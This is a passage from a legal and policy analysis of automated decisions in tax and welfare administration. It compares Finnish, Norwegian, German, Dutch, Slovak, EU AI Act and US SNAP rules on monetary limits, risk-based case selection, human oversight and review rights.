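The Government also pointed out that taxpayers ask for only about 1 per cent of the fees to be waived. This may be because nearly all the fees are correct, or because people with a good excuse do not think 55 euros is worth the trouble or do not know that the excuse counts. The 2023 amendment forbids the agency to charge the fee if there is a valid reason for the delay. But below the limit the agency usually does not ask about reasons, so it will often learn of them only when the taxpayer objects.

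### Small sums, poor people and repeated mistakes

A fixed limit treats 200 euros as the same loss for everyone. That is 4 per cent of a month's pay for someone earning 5,000 euros a month, but a quarter of the month's income for someone living on 800 euros, who may then fall behind on rent. An agency that has income data could set a lower limit for people below a certain income. It would use more personal data for each penalty, but only data it already holds, and only to give people an extra safeguard.

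The limit also applies to each decision separately. Many self-employed people report VAT every month. Suppose one of them is seriously ill for half a year and files six returns, each 45 days late. The fees come to 810 euros, but no single fee exceeds the limit, so the tax office may never ask what happened. The same problem would arise with benefits if a limit applied to monthly payments. A wrong deduction of 90 euros a month takes 1,080 euros from the claimant in a year. A limit should apply to the total the person stands to lose before somebody corrects the mistake, including losses from similar decisions in the preceding months.

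A limit per person also does not show how much a faulty rule costs in total. If a programmer miscounted the days and added 6 euros to each of 290,000 fees, taxpayers would lose about 1.7 million euros a year. No one would have much reason to complain, and an official who heard only the people charged more than 200 euros would see a small part of the overcharging. Small stakes can justify skipping review of individual cases, but checking the program remains just as important.

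### Norway and minor intrusion

A legislature could avoid a fixed monetary limit by allowing automation whenever a decision intrudes only slightly on the person concerned. The idea came up during the reform of Norway's Public Administration Act, for which a committee published a draft in 2019. According to the summary on Regjeringen, the Norwegian government's website, the draft allowed for full automation after a closer assessment of each field. Unlike the Finnish limit, a general standard can take account of low income and repeated losses. Its drawback is that the authority has to judge how intrusive its own decisions are.

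The test did not become law. Stortinget's *Lovvedtak 119 (2024–2025)* (2025), the text of the new act that Norway's parliament passed in June 2025, allows automated decisions if the authority meets the ordinary procedural requirements and the legal basis for the decision does not rule out automation. Decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR, which Norway also applies, need special legal permission. Article 22 has no minimum sum, so even a small fee charged to an individual needs this permission. The person then has a right to an explanation and to "manual control", meaning a human checks the decision afterwards. The government may make exceptions by regulation, but only if weighty reasons make them necessary.

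The new act is not yet in force. Pedersen's *Ny forvaltningslov* (2026), a presentation to municipalities, gives 2027 as the starting date. Until then, authorities rely on the laws for their own fields. Several of these laws forbid automating a decision that depends on discretionary conditions unless the outcome is "undoubted". This test depends on how certain the outcome is, regardless of how much the person might lose. In its consultation response, *Høringsinnspill* (2025), Norway's parliamentary ombudsman, Sivilombudet, agrees with the justice ministry that it can be hard to tell what counts as undoubted. Legislation for single fields also continues. Stortinget's *Innstilling fra kommunal- og forvaltningskomiteen om Endringar i bustøttelova*, a committee report from the 2025–2026 session, deals with a government proposal to give the state Housing Bank a clear legal basis for automated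 decisions on housing benefit.

The ombudsman's response also describes a case that a test of minor intrusion could easily have missed. The Norwegian welfare agency Nav used a system to reduce disability benefits without human involvement. Its income data came from a register that did not separate income that should reduce the benefit from income that should not, so some decisions were always wrong. If the individual reductions were small, an agency might have classed them all as minor. The ombudsman suggested considering a different condition, that all the information needed for a correct result be accurate and available in digital form. This condition would have excluded the affected cases whatever the sum.

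### How the EU AI Act sorts benefits and tax

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential public assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. Ordinary tax assessment is not on the list. Under the Act's preamble, AI intended for the administrative proceedings of tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement AI.

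A learned model that cuts an essential benefit by 30 euros is high-risk, but one that assesses 50,000 euros of tax generally is not. The distinction is defensible on average, because people who depend on public assistance have less to fall back on. It works badly when governments support low earners through the tax system, as they often do, because a family that loses a tax credit may be just as unable to pay the rent as one that loses a benefit. Whether such a credit counts as essential assistance should depend on its purpose rather than on which agency pays it.

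Most of the programs that the Finnish tax office and Finnish Customs use probably fall outside the Act. Its definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its output, and the preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. The high-risk duties therefore do not apply to a rule-based program however much harm it does, for example by stopping thousands of benefits because of one faulty condition.

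The Act's exception for listed systems that pose little risk covers, for example, those that perform only a narrow procedural task. The preamble's examples include turning unstructured data into structured data and sorting incoming documents. A model that reads the wages from a scanned payslip would seem to qualify, even though a misread figure can deprive someone of a benefit. An agency should treat such a model as exempt only if someone checks the figure before it affects a decision. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which means evaluating their personal characteristics or behaviour by automated processing. As in Canada, the first assessment falls to an interested party, here the system's provider, which decides whether the exception applies and documents its reasons.

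Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override a result and stop the system. They must also be made aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's answer. The agency using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. How much oversight is needed depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

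None of this amounts to final human review of every decision. Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it for certain systems that identify people remotely from faces or other biometric data, but it has no such rule for benefits. A benefit agency might therefore comply by having a trained official monitor the results and intervene when something looks wrong, even if a claimant's payments stop before anyone reads the file.

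These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including benefits. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply. In the meantime, a claimant who wants a human to examine an automated refusal must rely on the GDPR and national law.

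## Selecting individual cases for an official

Any exempt class a legislature defines will include some unusual cases. A tax return may be ordinary except that the employer went bankrupt in June and reported half the wages twice. No statute can list such cases in advance, so the agency has to find them. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer describe the hope that officials will concentrate on atypical cases and on tasks that need judgement and empathy. Whether officials get those cases depends on the selection rules.

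### Germany's four requirements

Selection is built into the German exemption for tax. A risk management system applies selection rules to each return and largely determines whether an official has a reason to handle the case. Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code has expressly allowed these systems since 2017 and requires tax offices to consider cost-effectiveness.

The section also sets four minimum requirements. The system must pick enough cases at random for officials to examine comprehensively. Officials must examine every point the system flags. They must be able to choose cases themselves for comprehensive examination, and the authorities must regularly check whether the system is achieving its aims.

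Officials can select cases for reasons that no rule covers. For example, an official who remembers that a landlord claimed for repairs that never happened last year can select this year's return for review, even if every figure in it looks ordinary.

Random selection finds errors that nobody thought to write a rule for, provided that the official looks at the whole return. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the Rhineland-Palatinate court of audit, notes that officials may not limit these checks to the points the computer flagged. Starting with the 2018 tax year, the state cut its quota for random selection from 3 to 2 per cent, in line with the other states. The cut saves 1,000 full examinations per 100,000 returns. It also lowers a taxpayer's chance of at least one random examination in 20 years from about 46 to 33 per cent, which still seems high enough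 to worry a careful cheat.

Under the older system, officials did not always examine returns individually. In 2006 Germany's federal court of audit criticised "green weeks", periods in which tax offices approved returns with little or no checking. Tax advisers who knew the dates could file their clients' returns in those weeks. A computer that applies the same rules all year is fairer, even if it sends fewer returns to an official.

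Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer write that German authorities have barely used fully automated systems so far, partly because the law is restrictive, while systems that support an official's decision are already common.

### Secret criteria

German tax offices are not allowed to publish details of their risk management systems if publication could endanger uniform and lawful taxation. For example, if taxpayers knew that a rule flagged work expenses of 2,000 euros or more, some would claim 1,990 to avoid being flagged.

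Secrecy was controversial while the reform was going through parliament. The trade union ver.di noted that the secrecy would cover internal instructions on which cases officials should check and which they should leave alone. Lutter and Kreth (2015), writing for German judges' associations, thought that secret instructions and secret criteria together moved too much of the legislature's power to the executive. Their concern is serious. If parliament requires everybody to declare a certain kind of income but an unpublished rule lets small amounts through, the tax office has in effect created an allowance that parliament never passed.

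CCC, an association of German hackers, made the more practical objection that a few people would inevitably know the criteria and could use them to manipulate their own returns or help others do so. Because the knowledge is worth money, CCC also doubted that the criteria would stay secret for long.

This is a good argument against relying on secrecy, but a weaker one for publishing every threshold, since that would give all taxpayers the advantage that CCC feared a few would have. Random selection is a better answer to leaks, because even someone who knows all the rules cannot know whose return the computer will draw. To meet the judges' objection, an agency can publish the kinds of rule it uses and show the exact thresholds to a court or an independent auditor. The Dutch State lost the SyRI case after refusing to show its model even to the judges.

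### A field that stops the computer

German taxpayers can also select their own cases for an official. If a return could lead to a fully automated assessment, the form must have a section or data field where taxpayers can explain why they think an official should look at the return. An entry there counts as a reason for an official to handle the case, so the assessment may not be fully automated. A taxpayer whose employer reported the same wages twice can use the field to explain this before the tax office issues a notice.

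The field is a cheap safeguard because it draws on the taxpayer's knowledge of what happened, which the agency lacks. It could become expensive if many people used it for trivial remarks. If 5 per cent of a million taxpayers wrote something and each entry took an official 20 minutes, reading the entries would take about ten officials a year.

It does little for people who do not notice the mistake. According to a letter from the federal finance ministry (BMF) about the tax forms, data that employers and other bodies report electronically count as the taxpayer's own statements if the form marks them as such or the pre-filled return includes them. Someone who skims the return and submits it therefore adopts the employer's error, although the statute lets taxpayers enter different figures.

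The idea is also harder to apply to benefits. A taxpayer fills in a return every year, but a computer may stop a benefit because of wages in a register without the recipient having filled in any form. The nearest equivalent is a letter sent before the decision, to which the recipient can reply.

### Finland's limits and contradictions

Erkki's claim for travel costs could trigger Finnish selection rules that detect different kinds of problems. A limit in euros selects deductions that would cost a lot if they were wrong. A signal from another tax might reveal that someone who declares no business income is registered for VAT. Contradictory data show that at least one source is wrong, regardless of the amount.

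Under these rules, most income tax decisions are fully automated. According to the Finnish Government, this applies to around 5 million of the about 5.5 million decisions on individuals each year, or about 91 per cent. The share is similar for companies, at roughly 430,000 of 490,000. For decisions on registering businesses and employers, it is below half, at 60,000 to 70,000 of 150,000. Registration often depends on what an applicant intends to do, and there may be no earlier data to compare with the application.

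Whether a case reaches an official also depends on the form in which information arrives. Taxpayers who remember a deduction after their assessment has ended can enter it in the online service, where the computer can process it, or explain it in their own words. For the 2018 tax year, the tax office had made about 27,000 supplementary decisions on such claims by March 2022, and only about 6,000 of them were automatic. Finland needs no special rule to send free-form letters to an official if the computer cannot handle them anyway. That protection may disappear as language models get better at reading letters, and a legislature that values it should put it in the statute, as Germany did with its free-text field.

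### What the rules miss

Selection can work well. In a hypothetical example, a tax office receives 1,000,000 returns, of which 20,000 contain material errors. The rules select 100,000 returns for review by officials, who catch 14,000 errors. The other 6,000 remain among the 900,000 returns decided automatically, an error rate of 0.67 per cent.

At 20 minutes per return, officials spend about 33,000 hours on the selected returns, or 2.4 hours for each error they catch. If the office had chosen its 100,000 returns at random, they would have contained only about 2,000 errors. Checking the 900,000 returns that were not selected would take 300,000 hours, or 50 hours per error, so it is hard to argue that officials should check every return.

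However, the rate of 0.67 per cent does not show whom the remaining errors hurt. Suppose 15,000 of the original errors cost the state money and 5,000 cost the taxpayer money. Rules designed to protect revenue might catch 13,000 of the first kind and only 1,000 of the second. The overall rate would be the same, but 4,000 of the 6,000 remaining errors would cost the taxpayer money. This is a realistic danger because an excessive deduction appears as a large figure, while one the taxpayer forgot to claim does not appear at all. An agency that wants an exemption should therefore report the two kinds of error separately.

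The officials also examined 86,000 returns in which nothing material was wrong. For most of those taxpayers, the examination means a later refund or a letter asking for receipts. If the 100,000 cases were instead new claims for a benefit of 800 euros a month, and the agency delayed each payment by a month, 86,000 people with correct claims would wait for a total of 68.8 million euros, and some of them would have rent to pay in the meantime.

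### What a flag is worth in law

The harm is greater if the agency treats selection as evidence of wrongdoing. *An Erroneous Determination by an AI-Driven Fiscal Program* (Zußner and Wang, 2026) describes the invented case of Mrs Lupin. An algorithm flags her as a possible fraudster, and she then receives a tax demand that the tax office cannot explain.

In Germany, a court would not accept the flag as a reason for the demand. The tax office would have to set out its calculation, and the court would investigate the facts and determine the correct tax. The flag would have no value as evidence in proceedings for tax fraud. A French court would also annul the demand, although Mrs Lupin could not see the program's source code, because French law keeps tools for detecting offences secret. In China, according to Wang, a court would probably annul a demand that relied on the algorithm alone.

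Keeping the reasons for selecting a case secret is easier to defend if the decision that follows rests on facts the taxpayer can see and dispute. A taxpayer does not need to know why the computer chose her file if the tax office must prove what she owes. But this protection begins only when there is a decision to challenge, so it does not compensate anyone for months of investigation that end without one.

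### The Dutch childcare benefit model

The Dutch tax administration also pays childcare benefit, and for several years it used a machine-learning model to choose which applications officials should check. The model was trained on earlier applications that had turned out to be correct or incorrect. It scored each new application between 0 and 1 for the risk that it was incorrect, and the applications with the highest scores were sent to officials.

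One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. A foreign parent living lawfully in the Netherlands could have the same right to the benefit as a Dutch parent. Low income could also raise the score, so the families most likely to be checked included those least able to manage if payments stopped.

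The officials who received these files could not tell whether the high score came from a suspicious number of childcare hours or merely from the applicant's nationality. Without knowing the reason, an official can hardly correct the model's mistake, and the "high risk" label may make an ordinary gap in the paperwork look like fraud. German officials, by contrast, get a flag that points to something in the return to examine.

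The affair had other causes besides the model. The administration also investigated whole groups of parents who used childcare agencies it suspected. It often reclaimed a full year's benefit over a small omission, under a harsh reading of the law that courts long accepted. Better selection would have spared some families, but those selected would still have faced that reading. *The Invisible Citizen in the Digital State* (Ranchordás, 2024) reports that the administration flagged, investigated and sanctioned thousands of people as potential fraudsters, although they had never intended to commit fraud.

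Ranchordás objects to systems that treat citizens as data points and judge them by the groups they belong to, such as women, immigrants or people on low incomes. But she does not want administrative law to solve this with many individual exceptions, because these would conflict with consistency and efficiency. That seems right for selecting cases too. An agency cannot get to know every applicant before deciding whose file to open, but it can leave out characteristics that are irrelevant to entitlement and tell the official what the computer detected.

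### Slovakia: scoring traders without a law

In judgment PL. ÚS 25/2019 of November 2021, the Slovak Constitutional Court looked beyond how an agency uses its scores and considered the automated assessment of individual traders' tax risk. Jančát connects the ruling with two Slovak tax authority systems: eKasa, which records sales and cash receipts in real time, and the machine-learning model that estimates the risk of VAT fraud.

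The Court found the assessment unconstitutional because it had no legal basis. According to Jančát, this applied whether the assessment led to a decision or to inaction by the authority. For example, if a score determines which of two shops the inspectors visit, it affects both owners, even though one never hears from the tax office.

The Court also described what a sufficient law must contain. The law must let people find out that such a system exists and what its consequences may be, protect individuals effectively against the system's mistakes, and require supervision of the whole system, including the quality of its data and its error rate. Jančát similarly recommends that future Slovak legislation on automated decisions provide for transparency, safeguards against discrimination, a specific authority responsible for each decision, and the possibility of human review.

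Germany's section 88(5) would meet much of this standard, since it provides a legal basis, examination by officials and regular checks, but it is weak on transparency. The Dutch model would have failed to meet most of the standard, because parents did not know that they had a score and the official who could have protected them did not know what it meant.

### How well American selection rules work

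The best figures on how well selection works in practice come from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps), which helps people on low incomes in the United States to buy food. State agencies must normally decide who qualifies within 30 days. Mistakes are common because many applicants have wages and households that change.

Thorn, Baier and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Risk Assessment in Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Payment Accuracy*, studied the tools that states use to select applications for a second look. Of the 44 agencies that answered their 2024 survey, 15 had such a tool, and only one of these had used machine learning to develop it. Several tools were simply checklists. In Kansas, for example, a supervisor checked a case before payment if the household had three or four members, a benefit of at least 400 dollars, and more than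 400 dollars in wages or child support.

The researchers applied three states' rules to samples of cases in which reviewers had already determined which payments were wrong. This table adds the invented tax office for comparison, and its percentages are calculated from the researchers' counts.

| | Cases selected | Errors caught | Selected cases with an error | Other cases with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
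| Invented tax office | 10% | 70% | 14% | 0.67% |
| Kansas | 6% | 16% | 23% | 8% |
| Missouri | 18% | 32% | 68% | 32% |
| Rhode Island | 90% | 86% | 46% | 67% |

Kansas and Missouri used their reviewers' time fairly well, but their selection tools missed most of the errors. In Kansas, the rules selected 13 of the 81 cases with a wrong payment. An agency could not use either tool to justify leaving the unselected cases to a computer, because too many of them contained errors.

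Rhode Island's rules for selecting SNAP cases for review caught 406 of 470 errors, but choosing the same number of cases at random would have caught about 425. The rules selected almost everyone, including every household with a benefit above 200 dollars a month. The cases they left out were more likely to contain errors than the ones they selected, although there were only 95 of them and the researchers could not test one of the six criteria. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Understanding Risk Assessment in SNAP Payment Accuracy*, the official summary of the study, still calls the tool effective at identifying cases with errors. Rhode Island does not have enough staff to review all the cases it flags, so in practice a family gets a second look only if an official has time.

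Whether selection reduces errors overall is uncertain. Thorn and colleagues could test this only for Minnesota. They estimated with one method that the state's tool had lowered the error rate by 1.4 percentage points, but found no lasting change with another. They warn against treating the reduction as a true effect.

### AI and the 6 per cent threshold

States now have a strong financial reason to select more cases for review. The federal government has paid for all SNAP benefits, but under a law President Trump signed in July 2025, states with high error rates must pay a share starting in October 2027. The error rate is the percentage of benefits paid above or below the correct amount, mostly by mistake (Lieb, 2026, *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates*). Nine states already have rates low enough to be sure of owing nothing at first.

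A state with an error rate of at least 6 per cent will generally have to pay 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the benefits, depending on its rate. The national rate in the 2025 fiscal year was 10.62 per cent. A state that distributes 1 billion dollars in benefits would save 50 million dollars by reducing its rate from 6.1 to 5.9 per cent, although its payment errors would fall by only 2 million dollars.

In Nevada, this has changed the agency's priorities. The Nevada Independent quotes a state official named Cantrelle, who said the state had knowingly accepted some risk of error to pay people faster. She added, "We're not in that world anymore." The state has hired SAS, a software company, to score its benefit decisions for risk every month. The system costs about $1 million, which is small compared with the potential penalty, which SAS puts at $52 million, even if the system finds few errors.

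Other states are doing the same. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the SAS system and expects it to be fully operational by early 2027. Florida's legislature approved $4 million for machine learning. Democratic members of Congress questioned that plan in August 2026, WLRN reported in *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026). Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) calls the new systems untested, and advocates told Axios that they saw little evidence of safeguards (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, 2026).

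Michigan has published some results for MiCARA, a system that combines AI with written rules to look for inconsistencies before an official approves a case. *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (States Newsroom, 2026) reports that the state wanted to review more cases. In three months, MiCARA carried out 17,500 reviews and identified $150,000 in potential errors, less than $9 per review. Officials have not disclosed how often it flags correct cases, so nobody outside the agency can compare the savings with the delays.

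Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say that their caseworkers still make the decisions, and Nevada says its system has caused no wrongful denials or delays. These states have formally kept final human review, but the Dutch officials also made their own decisions. A caseworker who knows that one more error could cost the state money is under pressure to take a flag seriously.

Supporters of the new law argue that accurate payments help claimants too. Rachidi (2026) writes in *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach* that many people have overlooked low-income households, whom improper payments affect most. A family that receives too little goes short of food, and one that receives too much may have to pay it back. CBPP, a research institute that wants Congress to repeal the cost-sharing, counters in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families*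 that a programme can be accurate and still fail to reach people who need it.

The way the error rate is calculated partly supports that reply. Reviewers check refused and closed cases separately, and mistakes in them do not count towards the rate that determines a state's bill. Suppose a caseworker has a flagged application and cannot tell from the payslips whether the family should receive 300 dollars a month or 200. Paying the wrong amount raises the state's error rate, but wrongly refusing the application does not.

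## Human review after the decision, on request

If an agency wrongly refuses a family's application, the family can normally ask for an official to review it. Most laws that drop final human review depend on this right. The arrangement costs agencies little because officials review only disputed cases. But it protects only people who notice the mistake, object in time and can get by while they wait for an answer.

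### Finland's condition for automation

Finland allows authorities to automate decisions about individuals only if those individuals can request a free review afterwards. Parliament added this condition as section 53f of the Administrative Procedure Act through *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen* (Finlands författningssamling, 2023, in Swedish). The review must cover every part of the decision, and the reviewer must be the authority that made it or one that belongs to the same controller of personal data. Section 53e bans automating these reviews, which prevents an agency from satisfying section 53f by running the same program again.

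The Act (published in English by Finlex) gives people 30 days from receiving a decision to request a review. The request must be in writing and explain what they want changed and why. The authority must treat the request as urgent, and people can appeal to a court only against its decision on the request.

If the law provides no free review, an authority cannot automate refusals until parliament creates one. The Finnish Government's *Regeringens proposition till riksdagen med förslag till lagstiftning om begäran om omprövning* proposed a free review for decisions on certain work-based residence permits and EU Blue Cards, which are permits for highly qualified workers. Its stated purpose was to let the immigration service automate those decisions. Applicants could then request a free review, but an official would no longer make the initial decision.

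### What the tax office may still automate

Finland's parliament approved exceptions for tax and customs in February 2023 (Eduskunta, *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 325/2022 vp*), and they took effect in January 2024. *Lag om ändring av lagen om beskattningsförfarande* (Finlands författningssamling, 2023) allows a computer to decide a taxpayer's request for review in three situations.

The first is a new claim or new evidence that the office accepts. The Finnish Government gives the example of someone who sold shares without reporting what they cost. The office then assumes they cost 20 per cent of the sale price, so a sale for 10,000 euros produces a taxable gain of 8,000. If the seller later enters the real cost of 9,000 euros online and nothing looks odd, the computer can reduce the gain to 1,000.

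In the second situation, the office annuls its decision and handles the case again. For example, a company that filed no return might face tax on an estimated income of 30,000 euros and a penalty of 1,500 euros. If the company later files a return showing an income of 25,000 euros, the computer can replace the estimate with that figure and cut the penalty to 500 euros.

The third covers supplementary decisions on information the taxpayer had not given before, such as a forgotten deduction. The computer treats the information as though it had been in the original return. The taxpayer can then request a review of the supplementary decision.

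Only the first exception expressly requires that the request be granted. However, the tax office cannot reject an ordinary request for review, even in part. Only the Assessment Adjustment Board, whose composition the law prescribes, can do that. Requests argued in free text, such as a commuter's account of working hours and waits at the bus stop, still go to a person.

Several organisations that commented on the draft law disliked the idea of a computer reviewing a computer's decision. The Government replied that this should seldom happen in income tax, because an automated assessment follows the taxpayer's own figures and an official handles any departure from them. This reply is less convincing for penalties, because an automated penalty goes against the taxpayer from the start. The Government dropped its proposal to automate reviews for VAT and other self-reported taxes because it had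 not identified typical requests that needed no individual consideration. Someone who disputes a late fee on a VAT return therefore still gets a human reviewer.

Parliament added the exception for clearly justified requests. The Government had wanted to automate a review only if the case left nothing for an official to consider. Finnish Customs has been able to approve requests for review automatically since January 2024, while an official issues any answer that is adverse or departs from the request.

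Other exceptions remove the right to a review. A taxpayer cannot appeal an automated refusal of extra time to file. Someone who objects to an automatically set withholding rate must first request a new rate and can challenge only the decision on that request. Payment arrangements also carry no right to a review, but Finlands författningssamling's *Lag om ändring av lagen om skatteuppbörd* (2023) lets applicants opt out of automated refusals, as the Government had proposed. The office must tell applicants that their request may still be approved automatically. By its wording, the opt-out covers only people who apply online.

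### Finland's 137,000 requests

Taxpayers made about 137,000 requests for review in 2020 and 124,000 in 2021. This table shows the Finnish Government's figures for the five largest groups in 2020, with the results the office had reached by March 2022.

| Tax | Requests | Accepted | Refused wholly or partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 76,758 | 73.5% | 16.0% |
| Property tax | 35,284 | 73.1% | 9.9% |
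| Corporate income tax | 11,238 | 53.6% | 5.1% |
| Inheritance and gift tax | 7,949 | 83.7% | 9.4% |
| VAT | 3,181 | 27.7% | 41.7% |

The remaining requests were still open, had lapsed or failed on formal grounds, or had led the office to annul the assessment and start again. The office annulled the assessment and started again in about a third of the corporate requests.

The acceptance rate of 73.5 per cent does not measure how often the computer got a decision wrong, because in most of the personal income tax cases the taxpayer was asking for a reduction for the first time. The office had correctly processed an incomplete return and then accepted the missing item. Some of the other requests disputed decisions that officials had made.

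An office might receive 100 requests, of which 70 concern forgotten deductions and 30 dispute something the office did. If it accepts 65 of the first group and 9 of the second, its acceptance rate is 74 per cent, but it has corrected only 9 mistakes of its own. The number of requests can also make errors look rarer than they are, because it leaves out everyone who received a wrong decision and did nothing. An agency that wants to use these figures to defend an exemption would have to record whether each request succeeded because of a new claim, wrong data from an employer, a faulty rule or an official's error.

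The figures are more informative about delay. The Government treats six months as the normal limit of a reasonable time. Of the personal income tax requests that the office decided in January and February 2022, 61 per cent had taken no more than six months and 85 per cent no more than a year. The shares were 9 and 80 per cent for corporate income tax, and 5 and 65 per cent for property tax. Customs, which receives about 14,000 requests a year, was also too slow, and its delays led to complaints and a written question in parliament.

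The Government blamed the tax backlog on a growing number of requests. Online filing had made them easier to send, and since the 2018 tax year the office had closed assessments earlier, which probably meant more people claimed their deductions afterwards. It expected to automate at most 10,000 to 20,000 requests a year at first. This is a sensible use of automation, because when a computer approves a forgotten deduction, officials have more time for people with real disputes.

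### Review rights in Hungary and Britain

Hungary offers much less time. Mäntylä and colleagues report that the law excludes an appeal against an automatic decision on an application. The applicant may instead ask the authority, within five days, to examine the application again in a full procedure. An applicant who spends a week in hospital may lose this right. The authority can take evidence in the full procedure, but the applicant may then wait up to 60 days. Mäntylä and colleagues think that a remedy limited to the authority's own re-examination would breach the constitution in Finland, where people can normally go on to a court.

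Requests for review still need a deadline, however. Finnish businesses that received a notice about their VAT registration could previously request a formal decision with no time limit, and some did so years later. The 2023 reform ended this by requiring the tax office to issue a decision that the business can challenge within the ordinary period. Five days is too short for a person who has to find a payslip or get advice, but thirty days seems workable if the notice is clear and arrives promptly.

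When an organisation makes a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement, Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires it to give the person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. On paper, these safeguards match those the Court of Justice listed in the SCHUFA case. The Act does not set out a procedure, but ministers can make regulations on what counts as meeting the requirements. It also does not require an agency to keep paying a benefit while the human intervenes, so a claimant has to look for that protection in social security law.

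### Who asks and who does not

Review on request makes the recipient responsible for finding the agency's mistakes. Riikka Koulu and Terhi Esko studied the statements that organisations and others submitted while Finland was drafting its general legislation, and they argue that digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers. *Empowering Citizens*, a University of Helsinki press release reprinted by India Education Diary, adds that efforts to digitalise public administration seem to overlook the ordinary citizen's perspective.

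The description fits. A factory pays and trains its inspectors and gives them the specification. A benefit claimant gets none of this and may not know that the decision needs checking. Claimants can check facts about their own lives, and supporters of automation can answer that people have always had to check their own tax notices and know best where they worked last month. Claimants are much less able to spot a faulty rule, because it may show up in each notice as a plausible number.

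Taxpayers dispute only about 1 per cent of late fees on self-reported taxes, which gives some idea of how many people don't ask for review. In 2019 officials decided about 3,800 requests for relief and granted about 1,400, or 37 per cent, at least in part. In 2021 they granted about 400 of 1,700. So a fair number of those who asked had a good reason that the computer had no data on.

Suppose 3,000 of 300,000 people request a review in a year and 1,100 succeed. If only 1 per cent of the 297,000 who didn't ask had an equally good reason, that would be another 2,970 people, nearly three times as many as the review helped. At the average fee of 55 euros, they would lose about 163,000 euros in total. A legislature may reasonably accept that when each person loses only a small fee, but it would be much harder to accept if each had lost a month's rent.

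People do respond when the sum is large and they have someone to help them. In 2021 the tax office made about 75,000 estimated assessments of self-reported taxes and cancelled about 40,000 of them, generally because the taxpayer had since filed a return. Many of these taxpayers were businesses, which often have an accountant.

People who need a benefit are in a weaker position. *The Appeal of Internal Review* (Cowan and Halliday, 2003) examined why so few homeless people challenged English councils' refusals to help them. Some did not know they could, although the council had told them in writing. Others doubted that the council would overrule itself, or were worn out. Officials made these decisions, so automation did not cause the low number of challenges. But automation removes the interview at which a claimant might have mentioned a missing fact without starting a dispute.

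In 2026 the Finnish parliament passed legislation that gives electronic delivery of official notices priority over paper (Eduskunta, *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 10/2026 vp*, 2026). This is quicker for most people, but someone who seldom logs in, or depends on a relative to do it, may open the message with little of the 30 days left. If they miss the deadline, the general act still gives the authority up to five years to correct a decision that rests on clearly wrong evidence. But the authority can refuse to do so, and nobody can appeal the refusal.

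An agency can sometimes act without waiting for a complaint. The Finnish transport agency refunds vehicle tax when, for example, an owner takes a car off the road. If an owner entitled to a refund has not applied within 12 months, the computer issues it anyway. Similarly, when an employer corrects a wage report, a benefit agency could reopen every decision that relied on the old figure.

### Whether payment continues during the review

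When a taxpayer requests a review of a tax bill, Finnish law requires the authority handling the request to suspend collection unless the request is clearly unfounded. The tax office receives about 10,000 applications for suspension a year and grants most of them. In 2021 it automatically granted about 4,000 and automatically refused about 2,000. According to the Government, it automated refusals only where the person had already paid the tax or had not requested a review, and officials decided the other refusals. The enacted exception is a little wider, because it permits an automated refusal whenever there is nothing for an official to consider.

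Under the Finnish act's general rule for administrative decisions, if a person may request a review, the authority must not enforce the decision until it is final. Applied to a stopped benefit, this rule would keep the 800 euros a month coming for at least the 30 days and, if the person requested a review, until the review ended. But another statute can provide otherwise, and the authority can enforce the decision immediately if the nature of the decision or the public interest requires it. A legislature that wants to exempt adverse benefit decisions should therefore state in the benefit law whether payments continue until the decision is final.

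Suspending a decision preserves only what a person already has, so it protects a recipient whose payments are about to stop but does not help a new applicant. The only remedies for a wrongly refused applicant are a fast review or a provisional payment.

Continuing to pay during a review also costs money. Suppose 100 recipients request a review that lasts two months, and 40 of them turn out to be right. If the agency keeps paying everyone, it overpays the other 60 by 96,000 euros and may have trouble recovering it. If it stops paying, it withholds 64,000 euros from the 40 who were entitled to it. The first sum is larger, but the agency can bear a loss for two months far more easily than someone with no savings. Continued payment also leaves the 60 in debt. Under American food assistance rules, a recipient who requests a hearing before a cut takes effect can normally keep receiving the earlier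 amount, but has to repay the difference after losing. Some people with good cases will turn down continued payment because they fear the debt.

In the *Connor* case in 2020, the English High Court treated a gap in payment as decisive. People whom the Department for Work and Pensions found fit for work could receive their sickness benefit while they appealed to a tribunal, but they first had to ask the department to reconsider, and it did not pay them during that stage. The court held that making these claimants go through reconsideration first was a disproportionate obstacle to their right to a court. The case did not depend on automation, but its reasoning matters for exemptions because it means that a free review by an official can itself harm a claimant if it delays when payments resume.

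Austria's proposed rule, under which an automated decision lapses if the person objects within two weeks, would avoid much of this difficulty. If a decision to stop a benefit lapses, the earlier award should apply again until the authority makes a new decision. Goldberg v. Kelly achieved a similar result for American welfare by requiring a hearing before benefits are stopped.

### Reasons that a claimant can answer

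A person can contest only what the notice includes. In Finland, an automated decision must state that a computer made it and where to find the authority's decision to introduce the automated procedure. Under the ordinary rules, it must also give the facts and legal provisions behind the outcome. An ordinary decision must name a person who can answer questions, but the amending act in Finlands författningssamling exempts automated decisions from this requirement. The exemption is understandable, since no official knows the case, but it leaves the recipient with a general telephone number when a name would be most useful.

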